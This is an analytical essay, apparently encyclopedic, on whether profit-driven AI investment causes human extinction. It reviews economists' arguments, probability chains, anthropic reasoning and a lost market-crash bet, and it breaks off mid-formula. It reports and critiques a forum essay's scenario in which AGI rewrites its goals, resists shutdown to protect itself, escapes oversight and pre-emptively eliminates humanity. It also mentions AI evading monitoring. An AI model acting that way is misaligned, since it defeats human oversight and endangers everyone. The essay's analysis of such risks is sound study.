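# Profit-Seeking Investment in Frontier Technology and the Risk of Human Extinction

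## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Some critics of the technology industry argue that investors profit from powerful new technologies while leaving the danger to everyone else, and that this will cause human extinction. They mostly mean artificial intelligence (AI), especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and perform almost any intellectual task a person can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others are spending very large sums of private money to build it. A number of AI researchers, including some at these companies, think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. The critics add that the danger is as great as it is because investors fund the work to make a profit.

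The argument extends to frontier technology in general, meaning the most advanced technology of its time, whose effects nobody yet understands well. Biotechnology is the other main case, because tools for designing vaccines may also help people design pathogens that cause pandemics.

The claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that markets spend too little on preventing extinction, so extinction is more likely than it needs to be. The strong form is that competition for profit makes extinction certain. In public debate, people easily shift between the two, partly because "extraction" and "extinction" each have several meanings.

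### Extraction and ordinary profit

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use "extractive institutions" to mean political and economic rules that let a narrow elite take income from the rest of society, as Spanish colonisers did with forced labour in the Americas. Extraction in this sense is a feature of a whole country's rules. The concept fits the claim about frontier technology awkwardly because Acemoglu and Robinson argue that extractive elites tend to block new technology for fear of losing their position, while the worry about AI is that it is arriving too fast.

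Mariana Mazzucato, also an economist, distinguishes value creation from value extraction in *The Value of Everything* (2018). A firm extracts value when it earns money by controlling or moving around existing things without adding comparable value. Economists call much of this income rent. For example, a drug company extracts value when it buys an old medicine and multiplies the price.

Kate Crawford, in *Atlas of AI* (2021), and the journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), use the word more literally. They mean the minerals in the chips, the water and power that data centres use, the text and images that companies collect from the internet, and the badly paid people who label them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same supply chain and adds that a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value,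 while much of the precarious data work takes place in poorer ones.

A company can make a profit without extracting anything from anyone. A baker who sells bread for more than it cost to make has created something that the customer prefers to the money. The argument about extinction needs a narrower idea, in which a company gains income by shifting a cost onto people who had no part in the decision. Economists call such a cost an externality. An AI company could pay its data workers well, buy its copper at a fair price and still expose the whole world to a danger it does not pay for. Another company might treat its workers terribly but make only a harmless product, such as a spam filter. Evidence of physical extraction therefore shows a real wrong without showing much about the risk of extinction.

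### Four outcomes under one name

In the strict sense, extinction is the death of every human being. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, described it as "no survivors, no recovery, no second act" in his 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction*.

Permanent disempowerment differs from extinction in that people remain alive but lose any say over their future, for instance under an AI system that nobody can switch off. Philosophers class both as existential catastrophes because in either case humanity loses its prospects for good. That grouping makes sense in ethics, but it makes estimates of extinction risk harder to interpret. Leigh cites a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; the median answers were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on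 the wording. A researcher who expected machines to take permanent control but leave people alive could have given a high figure. Leigh himself mixes the categories when, just after his strict definition, he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century, which covers all existential catastrophes.

In a collapse, a society breaks down and its population falls, perhaps steeply, but some people survive and may rebuild. If this happened everywhere at once, it would be a global catastrophe but not extinction. Leigh draws lessons about reacting late from Easter Island and Norse Greenland, but notes that these were small societies, not all of humanity.

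The fourth outcome is the end of a political order, which is the subject of Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), although the title suggests a stronger claim. Butterick, a lawyer, programmer and type designer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI, considers what happens if the technology works as its makers intend. In his account, employers replace workers with AI, and people who no longer earn their living lose the political leverage that came with it. The AI companies then hand out cheap goods and services, which he calls "goodies", and a private safety net replaces the state's. The American state cannot legally stop an unemployment cheque because the recipient criticised it, but a company could cut off a critic whenever it liked. Butterick expects citizens to side with whoever provides for them. He compares this arrangement to the Gulf oil monarchies,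 which distribute generous benefits and offer no democratic participation.

Butterick warns of the death of liberal democracy, "an extinction of democratic possibility", and calls literal human extinction "esoteric—a lightning strike". He says that even in the well-known thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, life would become dystopian long before the end. Everyone in his own scenario is alive, and he grants that most people may be materially better off. His essay deserves an answer on its own terms, but despite its title, it doesn't support the claim that profit-seeking will kill the species.

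### The argument in four links

Set out in full, the claim about literal extinction has four parts:

1. Private returns ignore the danger. Investors and companies count their own gains and losses, and most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people.
2. Finance and competition then bring dangerous technology sooner, and with less protection, than somebody who counted all the losses would choose.
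3. The harm reaches catastrophic scale: an AI system escapes control, say, or an engineered disease spreads around the world.
4. Nobody survives, or the survivors never recover.

The first half of the claim is fairly conventional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, treats the gap between company incentives and the interests of society as an ordinary market failure, in which a company has less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It also describes how a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, the report notes, but there is little evidence so far on how well these last.

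One of the review's examples is an AI tool that produces intimate images of people without their consent. The tool seriously harms its victims, and the company that built it does not bear that harm. This is a textbook externality, but it could not cause human extinction. Someone can accept that markets neglect third parties and that competition shortens testing, and still think extinction very improbable.

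A chain like this is also less likely to hold than any one of its links. If a reader gives each of the four links an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The chain is then more likely to fail than to hold, even though each link seems likely.

Even a complete causal chain would not establish the claim without a comparison, because saying that profit-seeking *causes* the risk implies that the risk would be lower under some other arrangement. Governments built nuclear weapons without venture capital. If a state laboratory racing against a rival state would have built the same AI just as quickly and carelessly, removing private investors would not reduce the risk. A proponent therefore has to name an alternative and show that it would be safer. That alternative could still include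 markets. It could be the present economy with strict liability for damage, a public monopoly on the most dangerous research, or an economy that no longer aims at growth.

### The proponents

Leigh makes the most modest version of the claim. He argues in his lecture that markets underinvest in the survival of the species, and that companies have stronger reasons to create dangerous capabilities than to create the means of controlling them. He regards technological progress as clearly good, but thinks the mix of innovation is wrong. He also blames governments, each of which would like the others to pay for prevention. He does not suggest that extinction must follow or that capitalism has to end. His version depends on the risk being real and on prevention being worth its cost, which makes it much easier to defend than a prediction of extinction.

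O'Neill and colleagues, who work in post-growth economics, go further. Their field rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. AI researchers use "alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend, and O'Neill and colleagues argue that there is also an *economic* alignment problem. They reason that if an economy does not serve human wellbeing, we can hardly expect the AI developed within it to do so.

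The paper proposes two mechanisms. The first is the familiar one of companies competing for profit, data and market dominance. The second is that developers working in a growth economy would in effect train AI to pursue endless growth, so a superintelligent system might come to treat people as raw material for its own expansion. This second mechanism is much less convincing. Developers train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, and nobody trains them to maximise GDP. The paper does not explain how a national economic goal would become part of a model's objectives. The argument reads partly as an analogy between two kinds of runaway optimisation, which is suggestive but is not evidence that one produces the other.

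O'Neill and colleagues do make the comparison. They write that the risks "would likely be much less" in a post-growth economy, because social benefit would guide development, sufficiency would replace exponential growth as the aim, the race between companies would ease, and strong policies would spread the gains. But some of these conditions nearly assume the conclusion, since easing the race between companies would itself reduce the risks from that race. Someone would still have to show that post-growth policies would ease it while rival states are still competing.

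Dave Rollo writes from the neighbouring school of steady-state economics, and in angrier terms. His *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania" and accuses a few technology leaders of gambling with humanity's future without its consent. He thinks the returns from replacing human labour are a main reason for the race to AGI, and names geopolitical rivalry as another. Rollo sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which has passed a resolution for a moratorium on AGI, so he evidently thinks politics can still change the outcome.

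The journalist Garrison Lovely brought the argument to the American left with *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that took five months and drew on conversations with three dozen people. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he argues that most of the money in AI goes into making systems more capable, more autonomous and more profitable, and that an obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages and no union. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, so he doubts that anyone would simply unplug it and suggests that shutting down the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He does not find this reassuring, because if corporations already pursue a reward at the expense of everything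 else, giving them a more capable optimiser makes matters worse.

Lovely does not claim that extinction is certain. He includes the views of researchers who think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, and in the subtitle of his later book, *Obsolete* (2026), he promises to explain how to stop the industry's race. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, describes it as treating human obsolescence as a problem of political economy. Some of his best material also suggests motives other than profit. He opens the cover story with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who has said that people should not resist "succession" by AI. These convictions concern the place of humans in the universe, and changing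 the financial incentives would not obviously remove them.

The strong form of the claim comes from *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by the pseudonymous A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the risks of AI are a regular subject. It argues that a company that keeps its safety limits loses to one that drops them, so the market favours recklessness. Governments, in this account, want AGI for military reasons and would build it in secret, so no ban can work. The paper predicts that an AGI that can improve itself will rewrite the goals people gave it. The AGI will also come to protect its own existence, because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, because somebody words an instruction carelessly, or because an army wants a weapon that the enemy cannot disable. It then escapes human oversight and, since frightened people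 might try to destroy even a friendly AGI, acts against them first.

A. Nobody says at the start that all this is inevitable, but presents several steps of the argument only as probable. Accidental self-preservation is "likely", a worldwide moratorium is "highly unlikely", and it is "possible but unreliable" that a few rich and powerful people might see the danger and slow things down. A. Nobody then concludes, without further argument, that there is no realistic way of stopping AGI and that the only question is when it will surpass human control. Similarly, the friendly AGI "would likely" decide to eliminate humanity and, a little later, "must". In between, A. Nobody allows that it might take total control of human civilisation instead of destroying it. So the essay's claim, read literally, is that the outcome will be extinction *or* permanent disempowerment.

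In July 2025 the same writer, A. Nobody, posting as funnyfranco, announced that the essays had become a book, *Driven to Extinction*. Its opening chapter softens some claims and strengthens others. AGI's escape is now "near-inevitable", and a friendly AGI might eliminate "at least part of humanity", which allows for survivors. The writer does not soften the claim about capitalism. Other people say that capitalist incentives "increase the risk" of unsafe AI, but the writer says that they "guarantee" it.

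ChatGPT's endorsement of the original essay gives no support to its argument. A. Nobody wrote the essay with ChatGPT's help, asked it whether the reasoning held up, and included its reply that the logic was highly robust. One reader commented that a language model tends to build on whatever frame the user supplies. The same reader had held long conversations with GPT from other premises and arrived at coexistence between humans and AGI.

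A more serious difficulty is that the word "capitalism" in the title may be too narrow. A. Nobody insists that states would race for AGI in secret whatever companies did, and writes in the book chapter that global competition would drive AGI forward even if corporate incentives could be fixed. If that is right, abolishing the profit motive would not prevent extinction, and the essay is about rivalry of every kind, with private investment as one example.

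## How can a claim about extinction be tested?

Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction by waiting for the outcome. If it comes true, no one is left to confirm it, and if people are still alive in 2050, a proponent can say the disaster is late. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen therefore dismisses such predictions altogether. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his premises one by one. He holds that a claim without a testable hypothesis is religious speculation and that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary proof. He also finds the idea contradictory because it requires an AI powerful enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug could derail it.

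*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, makes a narrower objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. It grants that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but argues that a credible theory should also predict something about the weaker systems that already exist. It describes a theory that makes no such predictions as "functionally unfalsifiable".

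That is a fair standard, and the claim about profit-seeking can partly meet it, because its first two links concern investors and companies that anyone can study now. Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear reactors, and they estimate how often meltdowns will happen by testing the pumps, valves and operators separately and combining the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes much the same for AI, such as measuring how often people notice dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then manage to stop it. It also insists that each step needs its own evidence.

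*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) instead sorts AI risks into observable ones, such as threats to jobs, and speculative ones. This division is less helpful here because one argument can start with something observable and end with something speculative.

### A test for each link

| Link | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private returns ignore the danger | Investors value a company just as highly after learning that its product could cause a disaster | Lenders and insurers charge the more dangerous company much more |
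| Finance and competition bring the technology sooner and with less protection | Developers cut safety tests when a rival is about to launch | Developers test just as thoroughly when a rival is close behind |
| The harm reaches catastrophic scale | In realistic trials, AI systems evade monitoring and keep running after their operators try to stop them | Operators keep catching and stopping dangerous behaviour as systems grow more capable |
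| Nobody survives, or the survivors never recover | Researchers identify a mechanism that would reach even isolated and well-supplied groups | Studies of severe disasters find that some groups would stay out of reach and could rebuild |

Even extensive evidence about the first two links may not settle the others. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. Researchers can measure spending on each, but they can't observe how much a change in either stock affects the probability. Leigh accepts that nobody can specify these probabilities the way an insurer would. So if companies spent fifty times as much on capability as on defence, we could infer something about incentives but very little about whether anyone would die.

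For the third link, Sienicki and Sienicki warn that results from today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones, and that recovery from a local breakdown is weak evidence that recovery from a global one is possible. Testers can also change their criteria after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, calls on developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, preferably before the test. A proponent of the extinction claim could do the same. If they count a cut in a safety budget as proof of greed and dismiss an increase as public relations, the budget cannot be used to test their claim.

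The fourth link is the hardest to support. *Extinction of the human species*, a review from 2025, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat or fail to respond in time. The review still describes some possible catastrophes as large enough to cause extinction.

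### Near misses and comparisons

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Leigh's examples are SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, each of which showed governments that a new pathogen could spread quickly. When COVID arrived, many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity. This is good evidence that societies underspend on prevention, but much weaker evidence against investors, since public health is largely the job of governments. Counts of near misses can also mislead, because an industry that looks harder for them will report more.

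Comparisons come closer to isolating the profit motive. A researcher can compare companies with different owners, industries with different liability rules, or countries that regulate the same product differently. But they usually differ in other ways too. A company with more investors may also have more capable models, and so more dangerous behaviour to find. It helps to follow one company through a change, such as a new owner or a new law, and to check whether the behaviour of similar companies without that change shifted in the same direction.

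### Combining the links

Suppose somebody gives the four links chances of 90, 60, 30 and 10 per cent. These are imaginary figures, not estimates. The chance that the chain has held so far is 90 per cent after the first link, 54 after the second and 16.2 after the third. After the fourth it is 1.6 per cent:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0162

More evidence that investors ignore the danger would change the total very little. Even complete proof of this first link would raise it only from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent, whereas doubling the last figure would double it.

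Each figure has to assume that the earlier links have happened. The 30 per cent is the chance of a catastrophe once companies have rushed out a dangerous technology with thin protection. The average over all possible worlds, including those where companies are careful, would probably be lower, and multiplying by that average would understate the risk. Splitting a claim into enough steps can also make almost any outcome look impossible. For example, ten steps with a 70 per cent chance each give a combined chance of less than 3 per cent.

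The chain covers only one route to extinction, and other routes add to the total. If an engineered pandemic had a separate 0.8 per cent chance of ending humanity, the two risks would total about 2.4 per cent, minus a little for any overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki also keep a separate term for permanent losses that involve no catastrophe, such as a gradual and irreversible transfer of power to machines. Omitting this term from an estimate of existential catastrophe amounts to assuming it is zero, but it does not belong in an estimate of literal extinction.

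None of these totals is the effect of profit-seeking. That effect is a difference between two risks over the same period:

effect = risk under the market arrangement − risk under a stated alternative

If the risk of extinction this century were 2.4 per cent with private investment and 1.9 per cent under a public monopoly, profit-seeking would *raise the probability* of extinction by half a percentage point. The claim that it *leads to* extinction would be justified only if the risk with private investment were close to 100 per cent.

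### How much one finding should change a belief

A finding should change a reader's belief in a claim according to how much more likely the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that pressure from investors shortens safety testing, which means odds of 1 to 9. A study then finds that companies test less in the months before they raise money. If this result is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, and the probability is 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25 per cent. The reader should take the claim more seriously but still think it is probably false.

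A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the probability to 50 per cent. Ten newspaper articles about the same study would barely change it. News that an AI company had raised a record sum would not change it if that news was equally likely whether or not the claim was true.

### Does survival so far show that we are safe?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that a record of survival can mislead, because no one can find in their own past a catastrophe that killed everyone. They call this blind spot the anthropic shadow. It also applies to the record of people living with nuclear weapons since 1945 and with ChatGPT since 2022.

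Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a supervolcano with a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period and a 10 per cent chance that humanity survives an eruption. On a thousand planets like Earth, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also live on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from these records would put it at one in eleven, when the true chance is one in two, or 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events that nobody could survive.

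The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a Martian who studies Earth's geology from a safe distance. If life on Earth lasts a long time, she can reasonably conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that someone on Earth with the same data has the same evidence and should conclude the same. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

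*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a forum post that criticises the anthropic shadow, quotes the popular version of the argument, that nuclear war could have destroyed humanity during the Cold War in 99 per cent of possible worlds and we would still find ourselves in one of the others. That is true, but survival would then have had a 1 per cent chance. If it had a 90 per cent chance on a more hopeful view, our survival multiplies the odds of the hopeful view against the pessimistic one by 90. Thomas expects philosophers to dispute how this reasoning treats one's own existence as evidence. Still, he seems right that survival is at least some evidence about the risk.

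Our survival of new technologies so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, mainly because the record is so short. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reason that if natural hazards often killed off species like ours, *Homo sapiens* would probably not have lasted 200,000 years. They conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They also test for observer selection, the bias that arises because only a surviving species can study its own record, and find that it at most doubles these limits in their simplest model. But they stress that there is no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced.

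The same method can rule out much less when the record is short. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving for 200,000 years. For the 81 years since 1945, the equivalent limit is about 2.8 per cent a year. For the four years since ChatGPT appeared, it is about 44 per cent a year, and almost nobody believes the risk is higher than that. The calculation also assumes a constant risk. If AI systems have so far been too weak to kill everyone, our survival to date is little evidence about the risk from stronger ones.

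Other planets can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the ages of planets to estimate an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters. Earth formed fairly late, which would be surprising if such disasters were common. Nobody has a comparable sample of civilisations that built advanced AI.

### A forecast with a date

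One proponent tied the claim to events that can be checked. "An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI", a forum post in Remmelt's series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), argues that humanity will be locked into a course towards extinction if AI suddenly takes off, or if companies start earning billions from large models within a few years. Remmelt expected neither and instead predicted a market crash, which would weaken the companies and give campaigners a chance to win strict limits.

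*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) describes a bet made in May 2025, in which Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would win if at least two of three things happened: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 fell below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's fell below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Remmelt put the chance at about 25 per cent and Abramovitch at about 4 per cent.

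By early 2026 Remmelt could no longer win. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $14 billion by February. The commenter estimated that each company had also earned enough in the first two months of 2026 to pass that year's threshold. Abramovitch agreed, asked for payment and offered another similar bet.

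The lost bet is only mild evidence against Remmelt's view of the market. The chance of no crash was 75 per cent on Remmelt's figures and 96 per cent on Abramovitch's, so someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour Abramovitch by about 56 to 44. The bet's terms also matched the theory poorly, because two of the three conditions measured the AI companies' revenue, while Remmelt thought a collapse in investment more plausible than a collapse in subscriptions. Remmelt's separate forecast of a 70 per cent chance of a large fall in AI investment and share prices by August 2029 is still open.

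The bet is even weaker evidence about extinction. Companies now earn many billions from large models, which is one of the two conditions that Remmelt said would lock humanity in. By that reasoning, the failed forecast makes the outlook worse. But the claim that humanity is "locked in" is no easier to test than the claim about extinction unless Remmelt says what would disprove it. One possible disproof would be a government enforcing strict limits on AI companies while they are still earning billions.

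## Why would investors fund something that endangers everyone?

The people who run the leading AI companies know about the danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) concludes that ignorance cannot explain why they carry on. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for their investors' behaviour, since these statements are public.

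Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites, had already offered another explanation in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a page on the website of the research group AI Impacts. She argues that people would often deploy a system they knew might cause extinction, even if they cared about humanity, because most of the loss would fall on others and somebody else might deploy such a system anyway.

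Grace imagines a developer who must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. The developer believes that at some size a model will threaten humanity, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this is the one. Cancelling the project would badly damage the developer's career. The developer values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as that career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career, which is smaller than the damage from cancelling, so the developer goes ahead. If cancelling would end the career, the developer would stop only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as their career.

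Customers face a smaller version of the same choice. Grace gives the example of a person who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. This person believes that relying on AI systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, and is troubled by it. But using an AI lawyer for one case would add almost nothing to the problem and would save them $9,900, which is a lot of money.

The developer has even less reason to stop if a rival is close behind. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will soon deploy an equally dangerous model. Stopping would then reduce the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. When every developer reasons like this, they race, even if each would prefer that they all stop.

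One part of Grace's argument looks weaker than it did in 2022. She expected such choices to be common partly because the disaster might come decades after the decisions that led to it. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. If the danger arrives sooner, more of it falls on the people making the decisions.

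### What a company and its owners can lose

Imagine a company worth $1 trillion that is considering a new project. The project would earn $100 billion and add 1 per cent to the chance of human extinction. Suppose we value each life at $1 million, a tenth of the figure that American agencies normally use, and count only the 8.2 billion people now alive. The expected loss to society is then:

0.01 × 8.2 billion × $1 million = $82 trillion

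The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The project therefore looks $90 billion better than doing nothing. The company would break even at a risk of 10 per cent, whereas society would break even at a risk of about 1 in 82,000 if the profit were the only benefit.

Customers would benefit too, often by much more than the company earns. But the total benefit would have to reach $82 trillion, most of a year's output of the world economy. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might think that possible. A person can also accept such a risk without making any money from it. Häggström mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI because it might save humanity from other dangers.

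Häggström is himself wary of multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, a number he takes seriously without treating it as decisive. His doubt applies less to a 1 per cent chance, which is not tiny. He also points out that a risk that seems tolerable for one release builds up over many. If each project carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 69 projects.

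The company's accounts don't include the harm to its owners, who would die as well. If an American investor values their own life at $10 million, a 1 per cent chance of death costs them $100,000. A founder with 2 per cent of the shares would gain $2 billion from the project, so it could still be worthwhile on purely selfish grounds. Someone who holds $10,000 of shares would gain only about $1,000, so they should want the company to stop.

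But selling those shares would not stop it, because another investor would buy them. The seller would face the same danger without the $1,000. Most of the loss falls on other people, which can explain the founder's choice, but the important point for the small shareholder is that somebody else will provide the money anyway.

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, widens the gap further for disasters that people survive. If the company caused $5 trillion of damage, courts could take all $1 trillion it had, and $4 trillion would still go unpaid. Its shareholders would lose as much from a $1 trillion disaster as from a $5 trillion one, so they have no financial reason to care about the difference.

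Abolishing limited liability would help with such disasters, but not with extinction. The law could make shareholders pay with their houses and savings, but after an extinction nobody would be left to sue them, hear the case or collect the money. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh adds that future people, who would lose their chance to exist, cannot sue for damages or buy insurance either. Any financial penalty for risking extinction would have to come beforehand, for example as an insurance premium.

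### Why prevention gets too little money

Leigh describes the same gap from the side of prevention. He uses M for the effort that goes into reducing the risk, and argues that:

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

The marginal social benefit (MSB) is what everyone together gains from a little more effort. The marginal private benefit (MPB) is the part of that gain that goes to whoever pays. Suppose the company in the example could lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by spending $1 billion on safety. That reduction would be worth $82 billion to the people now alive but only $10 million to the company, so the company would have no financial reason to spend the money unless the same work also made its products better.

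In Leigh's notation, the probability of extinction is π(A, D), where A is dangerous capability and D is defensive capacity. Prevention can change either of them:

dπ/dM = (∂π/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂π/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first product is the effect of holding back dangerous capabilities, for instance by delaying a model or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The second is the effect of building defences, such as alignment research or vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to a new disease.

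Leigh then names five forces that keep M too low:

- Future people have the most to lose, but they cannot vote or bargain.
- Survival is a global public good, so each country hopes that the others will pay for it.
- Companies and states gain profit or strategic advantage from increasing A, while much of the benefit of increasing D goes to rivals and later generations.
- The risk is too uncertain to price like that of a house fire, which has a yearly chance of about 1 in 300.
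- Successful prevention is invisible. Voters notice a government that responds to a crisis, but not one that prevents it.

Of the forces Leigh describes, only the one concerning innovation is mainly about profit, and he applies it to states as well as companies. The others would still hold back prevention if governments owned every AI laboratory. Leigh explains why prevention falls short but does not estimate by how much.

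### How much would be enough?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate what reducing that risk is worth. He starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with the COVID pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

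The benefit of spending also depends on how well it works. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, Jones shows that the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones's cautious first guess is 0.01. He multiplies this by a 1 per cent risk and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption to get 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

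His full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

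| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 per cent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Except in the last row, these figures give no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The average justified spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP with no weight on future generations and 18.4 per cent with a modest weight. With no weight on them, 65.1 per cent of the runs justified spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, but 33.1 per cent justified spending nothing, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it.

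One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that society invests far too little in AI safety, though its results depend heavily on how much people dislike risk.

Jones's estimate is weakest on the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk. It also depends on the level of risk. If the true risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, with everything else at the baseline, the best amount to spend is zero. Still, the estimate shows that a population that cared only about itself could have good reason to spend several per cent of its income on reducing the risk. This answers the common objection that worrying about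 extinction only makes sense for people who care about trillions of unborn descendants.

Jones's model has a single representative person who pays all the costs and gets all the benefits, so it contains neither investors nor externalities. A real American who gave up 8 per cent of GDP per head to reduce the risk would pay about $7,000 a year and barely change it. Even selfish people can therefore want much more protection as a group than any of them would buy alone.

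### Do asset prices reflect the danger?

Asset prices may not reveal whether investors expect human extinction, because nobody can profit from a correct bet on it. A security that paid $100 on the day after the last human died would be worthless, even if everyone knew that day was coming. A trader could try to sell it shortly before then, but would need a buyer who didn't realize that nobody would be alive to collect the money.

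Comparing the prices of ordinary assets also reveals little about whether investors expect extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that extinction would wipe out shares and bonds alike. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $150 in ten years and a bond to pay $100 on the same date. If they then come to believe there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction before that date, both assets lose a tenth of their value, and their relative price stays the same. A high price for AI shares compared with bonds is therefore no evidence that investors expect to survive.

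Chow and colleagues think the general level of real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, is more informative. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save. People who expect to be very rich also have little reason to save, because they will not need the money. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract lenders. A standard formula expresses this:

r = ρ + g/σ

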